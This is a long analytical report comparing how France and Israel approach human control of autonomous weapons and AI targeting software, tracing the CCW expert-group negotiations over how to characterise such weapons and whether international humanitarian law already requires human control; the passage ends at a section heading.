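# Human control of AI-assisted weapons: the positions of France and Israel

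## Human control, AI targeting and why France and Israel are compared

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift surveillance data, to suggest whom or what to attack and, in some weapons, to select the target after launch. Since about 2013, governments have argued over how much control people must keep over this work. France and Israel differ widely on this question. In a submission requested by the UN Secretary-General, France (2024) wrote that weapons operating "completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command must be prohibited. Israel, answering the same request, wrote that "there is no requirement under international law that refers to 'human control'" in the use of weapons.

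In the two statements, France mostly described a treaty it would like to see and Israel described the law as it stands, so a government could hold both views at once. The disagreement begins with Israel's further claims that existing law is a sufficient framework for any future use of such weapons and that prohibitions based on the idea of control would cause legal and practical problems.

Israel negotiates in the same UN forum as France and sells weapons to European armies, although it is not in Europe and European Union rules do not bind it.

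### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire from a town. It must find possible launch sites, identify what each one is, choose which to attack and with what weapon, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the damage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) group these tasks into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one.

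Armies can use software at nearly every step of targeting. During the search for targets, it filters video, phone data and other material that analysts could never review in full. During identification, it can search for correlations. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark a person as a possible target because their daily habits resemble those of people already under suspicion. Software can then rank the possible targets, suggest a munition and estimate the harm to nearby civilians.

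When governments promise that a human decides, they usually mean the approval step. By then, however, the ranking has already influenced which candidates the commander sees.

During the attack, software can track a moving target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already on a target list reaches a given place. Some weapons recognise targets and fire at them on their own. Afterwards, software can help estimate the damage. The first phase, setting the overall goals, was the only one still done mostly by people when Blanchard and Bruun wrote. They judged meaningful use of AI in that phase to be more an aspiration than a reality.

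### Proposing a target and selecting one

A targeting decision-support system produces information, such as a flagged image or a ranked list, and a person then decides whether to attack. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention, though states dispute the exact wording of this definition. People still specify the type of target in advance, and the weapon later matches that description to a particular object or person.

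An autonomous weapon that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher will strike the lorry unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nothing happens until a person accepts its recommendation and acts. The second arrangement may be safer, but that depends on how willing the person is to question the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, makes people less likely to question it.

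The safeguards differ too. Designers and commanders can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area of operation and running time, or give an operator a switch that halts it. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue, the important safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

The same system can be autonomous in one mode and not in another. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can therefore depend more on its setting and the orders given than on its hardware. Some experts also class landmines, which need no AI, as autonomous weapons. Within decision support, *Stop Saying “AI” (2026)* separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. That distinction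 seems right, since a program that only summarises intercepted calls can influence an attack without naming a target.

The treaty that France proposes would cover systems that apply force without further human intervention. The Israeli targeting tools that Blanchard and Bruun cite from the war in Gaza produce output for people, so they would stay largely outside the new rules even if the UN talks adopted France's proposal in full.

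### Three tests for an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, applies whatever tools the attacker uses, and both governments accept this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out three cardinal rules in its online casebook.

Distinction means that an army may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. For example, a drone camera may show a man carrying a long tube across a roof. The army may attack him if he is a fighter with a rocket, but not if he is a plumber with a pipe. In case of doubt, it must presume that he is a civilian.

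Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For example, a single rocket launcher against the wall of an occupied block of flats is a military objective, but a bomb that brings down the building could kill dozens of residents for a small military gain. The law gives no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage. The ICRC calls this judgement inevitably subjective and assigns it primarily to the commander, who must rely on the information available at launch.

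Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to verify the target and limit civilian harm. The commander in the same example might choose a smaller missile, wait until the street empties, and call off the strike if a bus pulls up beside the launcher. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is difficult to apply to a weapon that picks its target an hour after launch, because a person or the weapon itself must still be able to detect the bus.

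### Which treaties bind the two countries

Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, as Just Security's *Expert Guidance* notes. However, the detailed treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which France has joined but Israel has not. *Accession by France to Protocol I of 8 June 1977* (2001), a notice in the International Review of the Red Cross, reports that France acceded on 11 April 2001 and that the Protocol entered into force for France on 11 October 2001. It also mentions various French reservations and declarations. France had joined Protocol II, on non-international conflicts, in 1984. Israel is not a party to either Protocol or to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, as an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* notes.

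Customary law closes much of the gap. It consists of rules that states accept as binding even where no treaty between them contains those rules. The three tests appear in both places:

| Test | Additional Protocol I | Customary rules in the Red Cross study |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51(2) and 51(3) | Rules 1, 6 and 7 |
| Proportionality | Article 51(5)(b) | Rule 14 |
| Precautions | Article 57 | Rules 15 to 21 |

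Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* that state practice makes proportionality a customary rule in both international and non-international conflicts. This matters when the enemy is an armed group rather than a state.

Israel's Supreme Court takes a similar view of the Protocol. In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), which concerned the policy of killing suspected militants, it held that the customary provisions of Protocol I are part of Israeli law. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. The government argued that this time limit was not customary and so did not bind it, but the court found the whole provision customary. Israel could make this argument because it is not a party to the Protocol. A party is bound by every rule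 to which it has not made a reservation, while a non-party can contest whether each rule is customary.

The difference is small for the basic tests, so a French and an Israeli officer judging the same strike should be asking nearly the same questions. A new treaty on autonomous weapons, however, would bind only the states that joined it, at least until its rules became customary law.

### From the "loop" to "meaningful human control"

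Campaigners supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". A weapon with a human *in* the loop can select targets and fire only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human *out of* the loop selects and attacks targets without any human input.

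Labels such as "human in the loop" are less informative than they seem. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, sends its operator a recommended response within a split second of detecting a threat, and the operator must immediately decide whether to fire. This meets the definition of a human in the loop. Iron Dome has caused little alarm partly because it is defensive and targets munitions. The Harpy, by contrast, is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can wait over an area before diving on a target. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, listed it among weapons already in service that needed no human approval of the specific target.

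Human Rights Watch also used "fully autonomous weapon" for some on-the-loop systems, where the operator has so little scope to intervene that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. By contrast, the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers all human-supervised autonomous weapons as well as unsupervised ones, as Human Rights Watch (2013) explained in a review of the department's 2012 directive.

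A person can have a place in the loop without being able to do anything useful there. The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the Protocol I article on reviewing new weapons, took up this problem in April 2013. Its paper *Killer Robots* compared two official British statements. A defence minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". In a 2011 doctrine note, the military had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had said this could be entirely legal.

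Article 36 replied that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a bare promise of human control means little. It asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with some minimum requirements. Planners and operators need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. An Iron Dome operator who presses the button clearly performs a positive action, but it is harder to say whether a split second allows for adequate information.

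UNIDIR credits the group with coining the phrase, though robotics and arms control experts had already warned of the loss of "human control" in 2010. The new wording spread quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Of 26 states, only Britain answered that existing law was sufficient, which is close to Israel's current position. By November the campaigners had brought the phrase to Geneva, where Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked diplomats at what point human control ceases to be meaningful.

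"Meaningful human control" still has no agreed definition. UNIDIR noted early on that people understood it differently. Some think an operator must make every critical decision, above all the decision to attack a given target. Others think reliable design can provide enough control without anyone approving each attack. Speakers also began to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left open whether people must control the attack, the weapon or certain of its functions. UNIDIR did not think this made the phrase unusable, since the law of war already contains terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", that no treaty defines. The phrase is still in use. In its headline, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), from 18 November, calls for states to preserve meaningful human control "over the use of force", which is broader than Article 36's original "over individual attacks".

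### Why these two countries

France has been central to the diplomacy on autonomous weapons from the start. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November 2013, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States discuss autonomous weapons under this treaty in Geneva and decide by consensus. France launched the expert meetings in 2014. It now wants a two-tier approach, in which an additional protocol to the CCW would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

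Israel has wide combat experience. According to Blanchard and Bruun, reports of its targeting software in Gaza are among the reasons policymakers began to look beyond autonomous weapons to decision support. Israel resists new rules, but like France it defends the CCW as the forum for the subject. It called the CCW the most suitable place and warned that initiatives elsewhere could fragment the debate. The CCW works by consensus, which helps explain why both states favour it. France can seek a treaty together with the states that build these weapons, and Israel can withhold its assent. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

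The evidence on the two countries is uneven. France has written at length about weapons whose emergence it still described as "potential" in 2024, and its own targeting software has drawn much less public scrutiny than Israel's. Israel's submission has ten short paragraphs, and much of what is publicly known about its practice comes from journalists' reports on a war.

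## Which weapons count as autonomous

A treaty on autonomous weapons would apply only to the systems its definition covers, so governments have argued for years over single words. Much of that argument took place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafts possible rules on LAWS. France brought a two-category scheme to the GGE. Israel offered no definition in its 2024 submission but later tried to narrow the one the GGE was writing.

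### France's two categories

France, Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway produced a joint text, which France attached to its 2024 submission. The text defines a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) in much the usual way, as a system that can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets" by itself, and then divides such systems according to who sets the limits of the mission.

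A weapon is fully autonomous if it can set its own objectives or is capable of "modifying, without any human validation, their initial programme or their mission framework". Suppose an army sends out a weapon to spend two hours destroying rocket launchers in one valley. If the weapon finds none and can switch to attacking fuel depots, or continue into the next valley, without human approval, it is fully autonomous and France would ban it.

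A partially autonomous weapon performs critical functions, such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, within "a specific framework of action" that commanders set. The commanders must first assess the situation, and they remain responsible. A weapon that finds and destroys a launcher without human approval is still only partially autonomous if people chose the valley it searches, the two hours in which it operates and the type of target. The French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, draws a similar distinction.

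The joint text leaves out three groups of systems altogether:

- remotely piloted and tele-operated systems
- automated systems
- systems with autonomy only in low-level functions, such as holding altitude, observation or camouflage

The exclusion of "automated systems" is the hardest to apply, since the text does not explain where automation ends and autonomy begins.

France's proposed ban also covers lethal autonomous weapons systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause superfluous injury, or whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control as the law requires. Those prohibitions largely repeat existing law. The ban on weapons outside human control is new, and its scope depends entirely on the definition of "fully autonomous".

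### The description drafted in Geneva

In its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology. Such a system can identify, select and engage a target, and no human operator intervenes in those tasks. A system still counted if an operator had set the parameters of the target or if a particular use killed nobody. The GGE called this description a "characterisation" and left states free to change it later.

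A weapon has to perform all of the listed functions to qualify, so each verb narrows the description. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) traces the wording through successive drafts. In August 2024 it also covered systems that could "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but that phrase was removed in November. By May 2025 the chair had cut the list to "select and engage", reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it. Some states objected that the two are separate phases of targeting and that the shorter list could make it harder to distinguish LAWS from other weapons. The December text restored "identify".

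Restoring the word opened a possible loophole. Somebody always tells the weapon what a target looks like, so a state could argue that a person had identified the target and that the weapon was therefore not autonomous. The clause about target parameters blocks this argument. But in March 2026 other delegations worried that the description would now cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies already have and can use lawfully.

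The draft gained an exclusion during that session. By June it excluded a system from the characterisation when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. For example, an anti-radiation missile corrects its own aim by homing in on an air-defence radar's emissions, but it falls under the exclusion if the crew has already picked that radar. Sari notes that the missile moves towards autonomous target selection if the crew widens the search so that it can attack any radar of that type in an area.

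The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backed the version in the July draft as "workable and principled" and warned states not to reduce its scope. Several proposals before the GGE when it met for its final week, from 31 August, could have done so.

### Israel and the word "lethal"

In 2024 Israel insisted that any characterisation must stay focused on *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. At the last session the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed adding "with lethal force" after the words "engage a target". Israel welcomed the addition, according to the automatic transcript of 1 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

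Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Denmark pointed out that IHL rules on means and methods of warfare do not depend on whether a weapon is lethal, but it would accept the phrase for the sake of consensus. Norway and Canada could accept "with force" instead. Japan saw little danger, because the paragraph separately says that a system still counts when its use causes no loss of life.

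This long dispute matters less for ordinary munitions, since a missile that can destroy a lorry can also kill the driver. It matters more for systems such as those that can only disable electronics. The joint text that France supports does not raise the problem in the same way because its definition uses the phrase "apply force", although it also calls the systems lethal.

Israel also wanted the paragraph to describe components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage", rather than components that "can" do so. Its delegate said this linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. The choice affects weapons with more than one mode, such as the Patriot, which can engage by itself even when its crew decides every shot. Israel had argued in 2024 that it is problematic to discuss a weapon's legality based on its capabilities without considering the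 operational context and human input. Britain, Germany, Norway, Canada and others preferred "can", and the final wording, "is capable of", is much closer to theirs.

### The moment of engagement

Another of the chair's proposals would have tightened the exclusion for targets that people have already chosen. A system would have stayed outside the characterisation only if personnel had determined the specific target "and the moment of engagement". The idea came from Brazil, which had suggested referring to the circumstances of the engagement. Brazil did not want a weapon to be excluded merely because someone had chosen its target, if the operators could not predict the circumstances in which it would strike.

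Israel asked the chair to delete the added phrase. It said that the phrase made the exclusion depend on an additional condition, and that the essential question was who determines the target, "rather than the precise moment at which that determination is implemented". In Israel's view, a human has already made the critical targeting judgement once personnel have determined the specific target or targets. A loitering munition sent after one known launcher, but free to strike whenever the launcher came into the open, could have counted as a LAWS under the chair's wording but would not under Israel's.

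Other states had practical doubts about the phrase. China said that weapons set off by their targets have existed since the First World War and that their operators cannot know in advance when this will happen, so the addition would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous. Japan and Greece questioned whether the addition was technically feasible. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Israel was willing to consider both, though it thought "circumstances" might need a qualifier. Singapore added that people can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them.

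Israel's argument works well for distinction, because a rocket launcher that is a military objective at noon is normally still one at four o'clock. The argument works less well for proportionality, because the number of civilians beside the launcher may have changed completely by then. Brazil's concern about unpredictable circumstances is therefore more relevant to the legal tests than Israel's answer implies. However, a weapon outside the characterisation remains subject to IHL, as Denmark noted in the same debate. It would avoid only the extra measures that the GGE attached to LAWS, which in the December text included limits on how long and over what area a system operates, and on how many times it may engage.

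### Paragraph 25 of the final report

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a date that EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also gives. The characterisation is in paragraph 25. It covers a system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. The paragraph has three subparagraphs:

- **25(a)** says that a system still counts when people have determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". It does not count when they have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".
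- **25(b)** deals with effects and keeps a system inside the characterisation when its use does not kill anyone.
- **25(c)** leaves room for different understandings in future.

The word "specific" before "group" was a late addition. Without it, a state could have argued that "all enemy tanks in this district" was a group its officers had determined, and 25(a) would have excluded almost every weapon it was meant to include.

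Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the GGE understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group of targets is a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", for example "a particular formation that the personnel identified". This differs from a category or class within which the system itself determines which objects to engage. A weapon programmed to find targets of a certain class therefore still falls under the characterisation. The chair also said that a system's design purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and that the GGE had considered proposals based on them but had not adopted them.

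This understanding helps with tanks but does not settle a harder case, in which personnel load a weapon with the identities of three enemy fighters in different parts of a town. Norway had said on 1 September, about an earlier wording, that such a list should not count as a specific group, whereas a convoy "moving down that road" should, because its members are together in space and time. Israel had spoken of a "specific target or specific targets" and did not require them to be together. The chair's words could support either reading, because the fighters are a grouping that personnel determined but are hardly a formation.

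Paragraph 25 kept its number from the July draft, but some later paragraphs changed number when the chair deleted one about manufacturing. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the July draft and a second draft dated 3 September separately from the final report.

### Five weapons under the three approaches

The table applies each approach to five systems. Israel's column is inferred from its 2024 submission and its statements in Geneva, because neither contains a full definition.

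| System | France's joint text | Israel's stated positions | GGE paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Outside | Outside | Outside if people choose each target |
| Software that lists targets | Outside | Outside | Outside on its own |
| Loitering munition sent after a class of vehicle | Inside, partially autonomous: regulate | Probably inside, but existing law is sufficient | Inside |
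| Automatic air-defence gun | Unclear: may be "automated" | Unclear: may depend on "lethal" | Inside, on the chair's reading |
| Swarm that rewrites its mission | Inside, fully autonomous: ban | Probably inside, but existing law is sufficient | Inside; a person should authorise the change |

The remotely piloted drone is the easiest weapon to classify. France names it among the exclusions, and under paragraph 25(a) the crew has determined the specific target. A drone that also has an automatic mode would count as autonomous whenever its crew let that mode choose the target.

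**Software that lists targets** applies no force, so it stays outside all three approaches. The August 2024 draft might have changed this, because it referred to systems that "support" identification and selection. The wording about components that work together still matters because, as Sari explains, the functions of an autonomous weapon can be spread across several components, including some outside the munition. If an army connects its targeting software to armed drones that attack the listed targets without anyone's approval, the combination could be a LAWS even though the software alone is not. Much depends on whether officers have determined the specific targets or have only accepted the software's list. Israel had complained that the earlier phrase "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially broad in scope, and it called "operate together" a positive step.

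A loitering munition that searches for a class of vehicle is the standard example of a LAWS. Sari uses the Israeli Harpy to show the process, although it looks for radars rather than vehicles. The Harpy flies to an area that people have set, searches for emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match. France would regulate such a weapon and require limits on the duration, area and objectives of its mission. The GGE's paragraph 25(a) covers the vehicle-seeking munition if its operators have chosen only the class of vehicle, but excludes it if they send it after one particular vehicle. The French joint text has no such exclusion, so it may cover weapons that paragraph 25(a) leaves out.

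**The automatic air-defence gun** shows the weakest point in France's list of exclusions, which is that France excludes automated systems without defining them. The American Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at incoming threats, then checks the result, all without operator input during the engagement. This fits France's definition of a LAWS almost word for word, yet many people would call the gun "automated". Britain argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets according to parameters that its controller specifies and does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning.

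Paragraph 25 does not exclude automated or defensive systems. A gun that shoots at incoming missiles chooses its targets within that class, and the chair ruled out any test based on a weapon's primary function. A government that wanted to exclude such guns could still argue that a system which shoots only at munitions is not lethal, and Israel's emphasis on the word "lethal" would support that argument. The government could also use paragraph 25(c) to ask for an exclusion later.

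**The swarm that rewrites its mission** shows the difference between the approaches most clearly. France would ban it if it can change its mission framework without human validation. Israel opposes prohibitions based on the idea of control and would ask whether the swarm can comply with IHL in its operational context. The GGE's December text fell between the two. It prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, which might include the swarm, but it did not ban a weapon merely for being outside human control. Under that text, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The corresponding measure in the 4 September text is in paragraph 36(d), under "control and human judgment".

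It is still unclear what counts as rewriting a mission, for example whether drones do so when they reroute around a storm or divide targets among themselves. On the day of adoption, Turkey stated that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. In its submission, France asks that people approve any "substantial" modification of the parameters, which also leaves room for small changes without approval.

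### Would France ban only weapons that nobody has?

The obvious criticism of the French scheme is that its one new prohibition covers only weapons that armies don't want. Officers want weapons they can control, and a weapon that set its own objectives could get in the way of friendly units, widen a war or be wasted on the wrong target. The weapons already in use, such as the Harpy, fall into the category that France would permit under regulation.

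Sari's account of the technology supports part of this criticism. Even headquarters, which have the most computing power and data, have automated only separate targeting tasks, not the whole process. A weapon that did everything alone would need computing capacity close to that of an intelligence centre. The most frequently cited example of an autonomous weapon is the Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munition. A UN panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in 2020 and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that the panel's account does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets. Even if it did, France would treat it as partially autonomous unless it could also change its objectives or mission framework.

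France's definition also covers a weapon that has no war aims of its own but changes its programme or mission framework without validation. Some governments have a reason to want a degree of that freedom. On 1 September Turkey asked the GGE to soften the limit on changing mission parameters, arguing that systems must keep some autonomy to complete their mission or defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. Jamming is a common reason for giving weapons more autonomy. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator cannot receive validation, so depending on how much it may then change, it could come close to the category that France would prohibit.

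France's 2024 submission suggests a reason to ban a weapon before it exists. France says autonomy will enter weapons gradually, and it asks for a committee of independent technical experts to watch new developments so that states can add measures for problems they have not yet identified. France also argues that rules should not unduly hamper partially autonomous weapons, because more precise information and force can reduce harm to civilians. It would control these weapons through regulation, including testing, training, legal reviews and limits on targets, duration and area.

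The ICRC's August paper instead asked for a ban on any LAWS triggered by a person's presence or with a target profile that represents people, whatever its degree of autonomy. It would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary civilian bus by the time a weapon finds it, whereas a tank is unlikely to change in this way. These rules would restrict weapons that armies could field now. France did not include them in its proposal, and on 3 September 2026 it told the GGE that it could accept a revised draft, according to the United Nations transcript.

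The criticism is therefore mostly right about the ban but less fair to the proposal as a whole, which depends on its rules for partially autonomous weapons. Those rules are weaker than the ban. The joint text says the future instrument "should prohibit" fully autonomous weapons, but should only "call on" states to take the necessary measures for partially autonomous ones.

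## Whether the law requires human control

France bases its rules for partially autonomous weapons on a claim about existing law. On 1 September 2026 its delegate told the GGE that commanders must control the autonomous systems they deploy, because they cannot otherwise comply with IHL. That afternoon Israel's delegate said that control and judgement are possible means of complying with IHL, not standalone rules of it. The disagreement matters most for a state that never joins a treaty on autonomous weapons. If France is right, existing law already requires such a state to keep some form of control over these weapons, whereas if Israel is right, it requires only that the state's attacks be lawful.

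### France: from foreseeable effects to control

France argues that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires commanders to reasonably anticipate that a weapon's effects will fall on a specific military objective and that harm to protected people and property will stay limited. Commanders must therefore control the systems they deploy. In its view, the degree and kind of control they need depend on the system, its mission, where it is used and anything else the command considers relevant.

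The delegate spoke in French, and the United Nations transcript records the interpreter's English. France's own written statements in English support most of the interpreter's version. In 2024 France wrote that human control "may take various forms" and that people can exercise it at various stages of a weapon's life.

The same submission sets out what France means by "sufficient human control". People must make informed decisions about deploying and using a weapon. They must also have enough information about the potential target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure that the force is lawful. France then lists four things that people must do or be able to do "to the extent required by international humanitarian law":

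- understand how the system works, what effects it has and how it is likely to interact with its environment, so that they can predict and explain its behaviour
- define and validate the rules of use, the rules of engagement and a mission framework with limits on time, space and objectives
- monitor the system's reliability and usability during deployment, and approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters
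- judge whether the use complies with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and so take the critical decisions on the use of force

In the earlier example of a weapon that spends two hours searching one valley for rocket launchers, an officer who met these conditions would know how often its sensors confuse a lorry with a launcher, would have set the search area and time limit, and would notice if the sensors began to fail. The list does not clearly require the officer to approve the strike on each launcher, although "critical decisions" could be read to require this.

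The words "to the extent required by international humanitarian law" limit every condition on France's list. If IHL does not require anyone to monitor a weapon after launch, the list does not require it either. The list is therefore France's interpretation of the law, not separate evidence that the interpretation is right.

### Israel: control as a means

Israel distinguishes the primary rules of IHL, such as bans on particular weapons and the rules on targeting, from legal or practical considerations that are not rules in themselves, including control, responsibility, foreseeability, predictability and reliability. It accepts that some of these matter in other fields, such as criminal law, or have a practical meaning when armed forces apply IHL. But it holds that human control "is not an end in and of itself" and that other concepts might serve the same obligations equally well.

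Several governments made similar arguments at the September session. Turkey said a customary rule needs consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law obliges them to act that way. It saw neither for human control, since practice with autonomous weapons is still forming. The United States agreed that control and judgement have no status in customary law. The Czech Republic, an EU member, said the decisive question was whether an army could use a system lawfully in the expected circumstances, not whether the system had autonomous functions.

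Delegations had already raised this objection at the March session, according to Varella's (2026) account for the women's peace organisation WILPF, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. They argued that human control is not part of existing IHL. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether the safeguards meet present-day challenges rather than whether the words have appeared in IHL before. Pakistan's argument is a good reason to write a new rule, but it does not show that IHL already contains one.

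### What the duties themselves require

France needs to show that commanders cannot perform their existing legal duties without human control, but it does not need a treaty article that uses that term. Some of these duties support its argument more strongly than others.

**Distinction** obliges an attacker to direct the attack at a military objective. If nobody knows what a weapon will strike, nobody has directed it at anything, so the French inference is correct at least in that case. Reliability also matters, although Israel does not count it as a rule, because an officer who has no idea how often the weapon mistakes lorries for launchers cannot say what the attack is aimed at. But an attacker can satisfy the duty without anyone watching the weapon if it reliably recognises enemy radars and the area contains nothing else to hit.

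Proportionality depends on what the attacker expects to happen. Britain pointed out to the GGE that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgements about expected effects. Singapore added that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Israel is therefore right that predictability is not a separate rule. But a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot judge whether an attack would be proportionate, so in that case it makes little practical difference whether predictability is a rule or a means of complying with one.

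Israel's position on whether a person must do the weighing is less clear. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, its delegate said that the law does not require "human determination". Read literally, this goes further than the American position. The United States accepted that the rules on attack require people to make certain judgements in good faith, a formula the GGE had agreed in 2019, and rejected only a duty to make a specific finding of legal compliance. But Israel was willing to consider adding the good-faith language, and its own draft kept the statement that human judgement is needed. It seems to object to requiring a fresh determination for every use, not to human judgement as such.

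**Precautions** are harder to perform in advance. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only "if it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If a munition sends no information back after launch and cannot detect the problem itself, it does not become apparent to anyone, and a lawyer could argue that the duty never arises.

The opening words of Article 57 narrow this gap by requiring armed forces to take **constant care** to spare civilians throughout their operations. Norway told the GGE that this requires them to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so a judgement made before activation will not always be enough. Reassessment may be unnecessary when a weapon operates for two minutes over empty desert, but it is probably needed when the weapon spends two hours over a valley with a road through it. An army that cannot reassess in such a case may have to shorten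 the mission or choose another weapon. The rules on precautions are also customary law, so they bind Israel even though it has not joined Protocol I.

These duties require someone to be able to foresee and limit what the weapon does, and the need to check again grows with the length of the mission and the number of civilians nearby. This is more than Israel concedes but less than the phrase "human control" suggests, since the duties do not require a person to supervise every autonomous weapon all the time.

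### Controlling a weapon and controlling its effects

The ICRC holds that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon system itself. It derives this requirement from existing rules under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

An operator can have strong control over a weapon but weak control over its effects, or the reverse. A crew that releases an anti-tank munition for ten minutes over a closed training ground full of enemy tanks cannot steer it but has a good idea of what it will hit. A drone pilot who steers a missile through a chosen window has excellent control of the missile, but much poorer control over its effects if the pilot does not know who is in the room.

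France speaks of controlling systems, but its reasons are all about effects, so its legal argument is close to the ICRC's. It also accepts that control can be indirect. Direct control means that a person steers the weapon, approves its attack or can stop it during the operation. Indirect control means that people build limits into the system or set them beforehand. The Czech delegate gave as examples a permissible target profile, a geographical area, a time limit, and conditions for activation and termination. The delegate also warned that indirect control must not mean handing the legal judgement to another autonomous system. Software may classify an object as a launcher, but people must decide under what conditions an army may attack launchers.

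Like France, Israel accepts indirect control. It says that people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operational parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The two governments agree on this point more than their 2024 submissions suggest, but they still disagree on whether the law requires commanders to have some form of control.

### Where to put the word "human"

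The agreed vocabulary had been weakening for some time. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Sweden said was already a compromise for supporters of "meaningful human control". In March the United States would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reports that many delegations rejected this as insufficient. The July draft still had "human judgment and control". Before the last session the chair suggested changing the order to "control and human judgment", because some delegations thought attaching "human" to "control" was ambiguous.

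The new word order expressly applies "human" only to judgement, whereas the old order applied it to both nouns. Israel supported the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested ongoing human control over the system's operation. The United States said that the GGE had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons have contained automated measures of control for decades.

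Portugal feared that readers would take the new phrase to allow control without a human in the loop. Egypt feared that a state could call a system compliant because of its technical mechanisms alone, treating human judgement as secondary. Egypt, Pakistan and Austria also thought the order of the words illogical, since a person must judge a situation before deciding how to control the weapon in it. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the control paragraph among the key elements to keep, and its delegate asked that "human" apply to both words.

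Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. For example, a software boundary that stops a munition leaving its assigned area is a control, though nobody operates it at that moment. Pakistan answered that people decide on the area, the duration and the target profile, and "there is no other actor who would do these things". Pakistan seems right that such limits come from people. But the chair began the next sentence by stating that human beings exercise the control, which met much of the concern, and Spain and Greece accepted the new order on that basis. France did not object. Germany preferred the old order but considered the content of the paragraphs more important.

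### Three versions of paragraph 36

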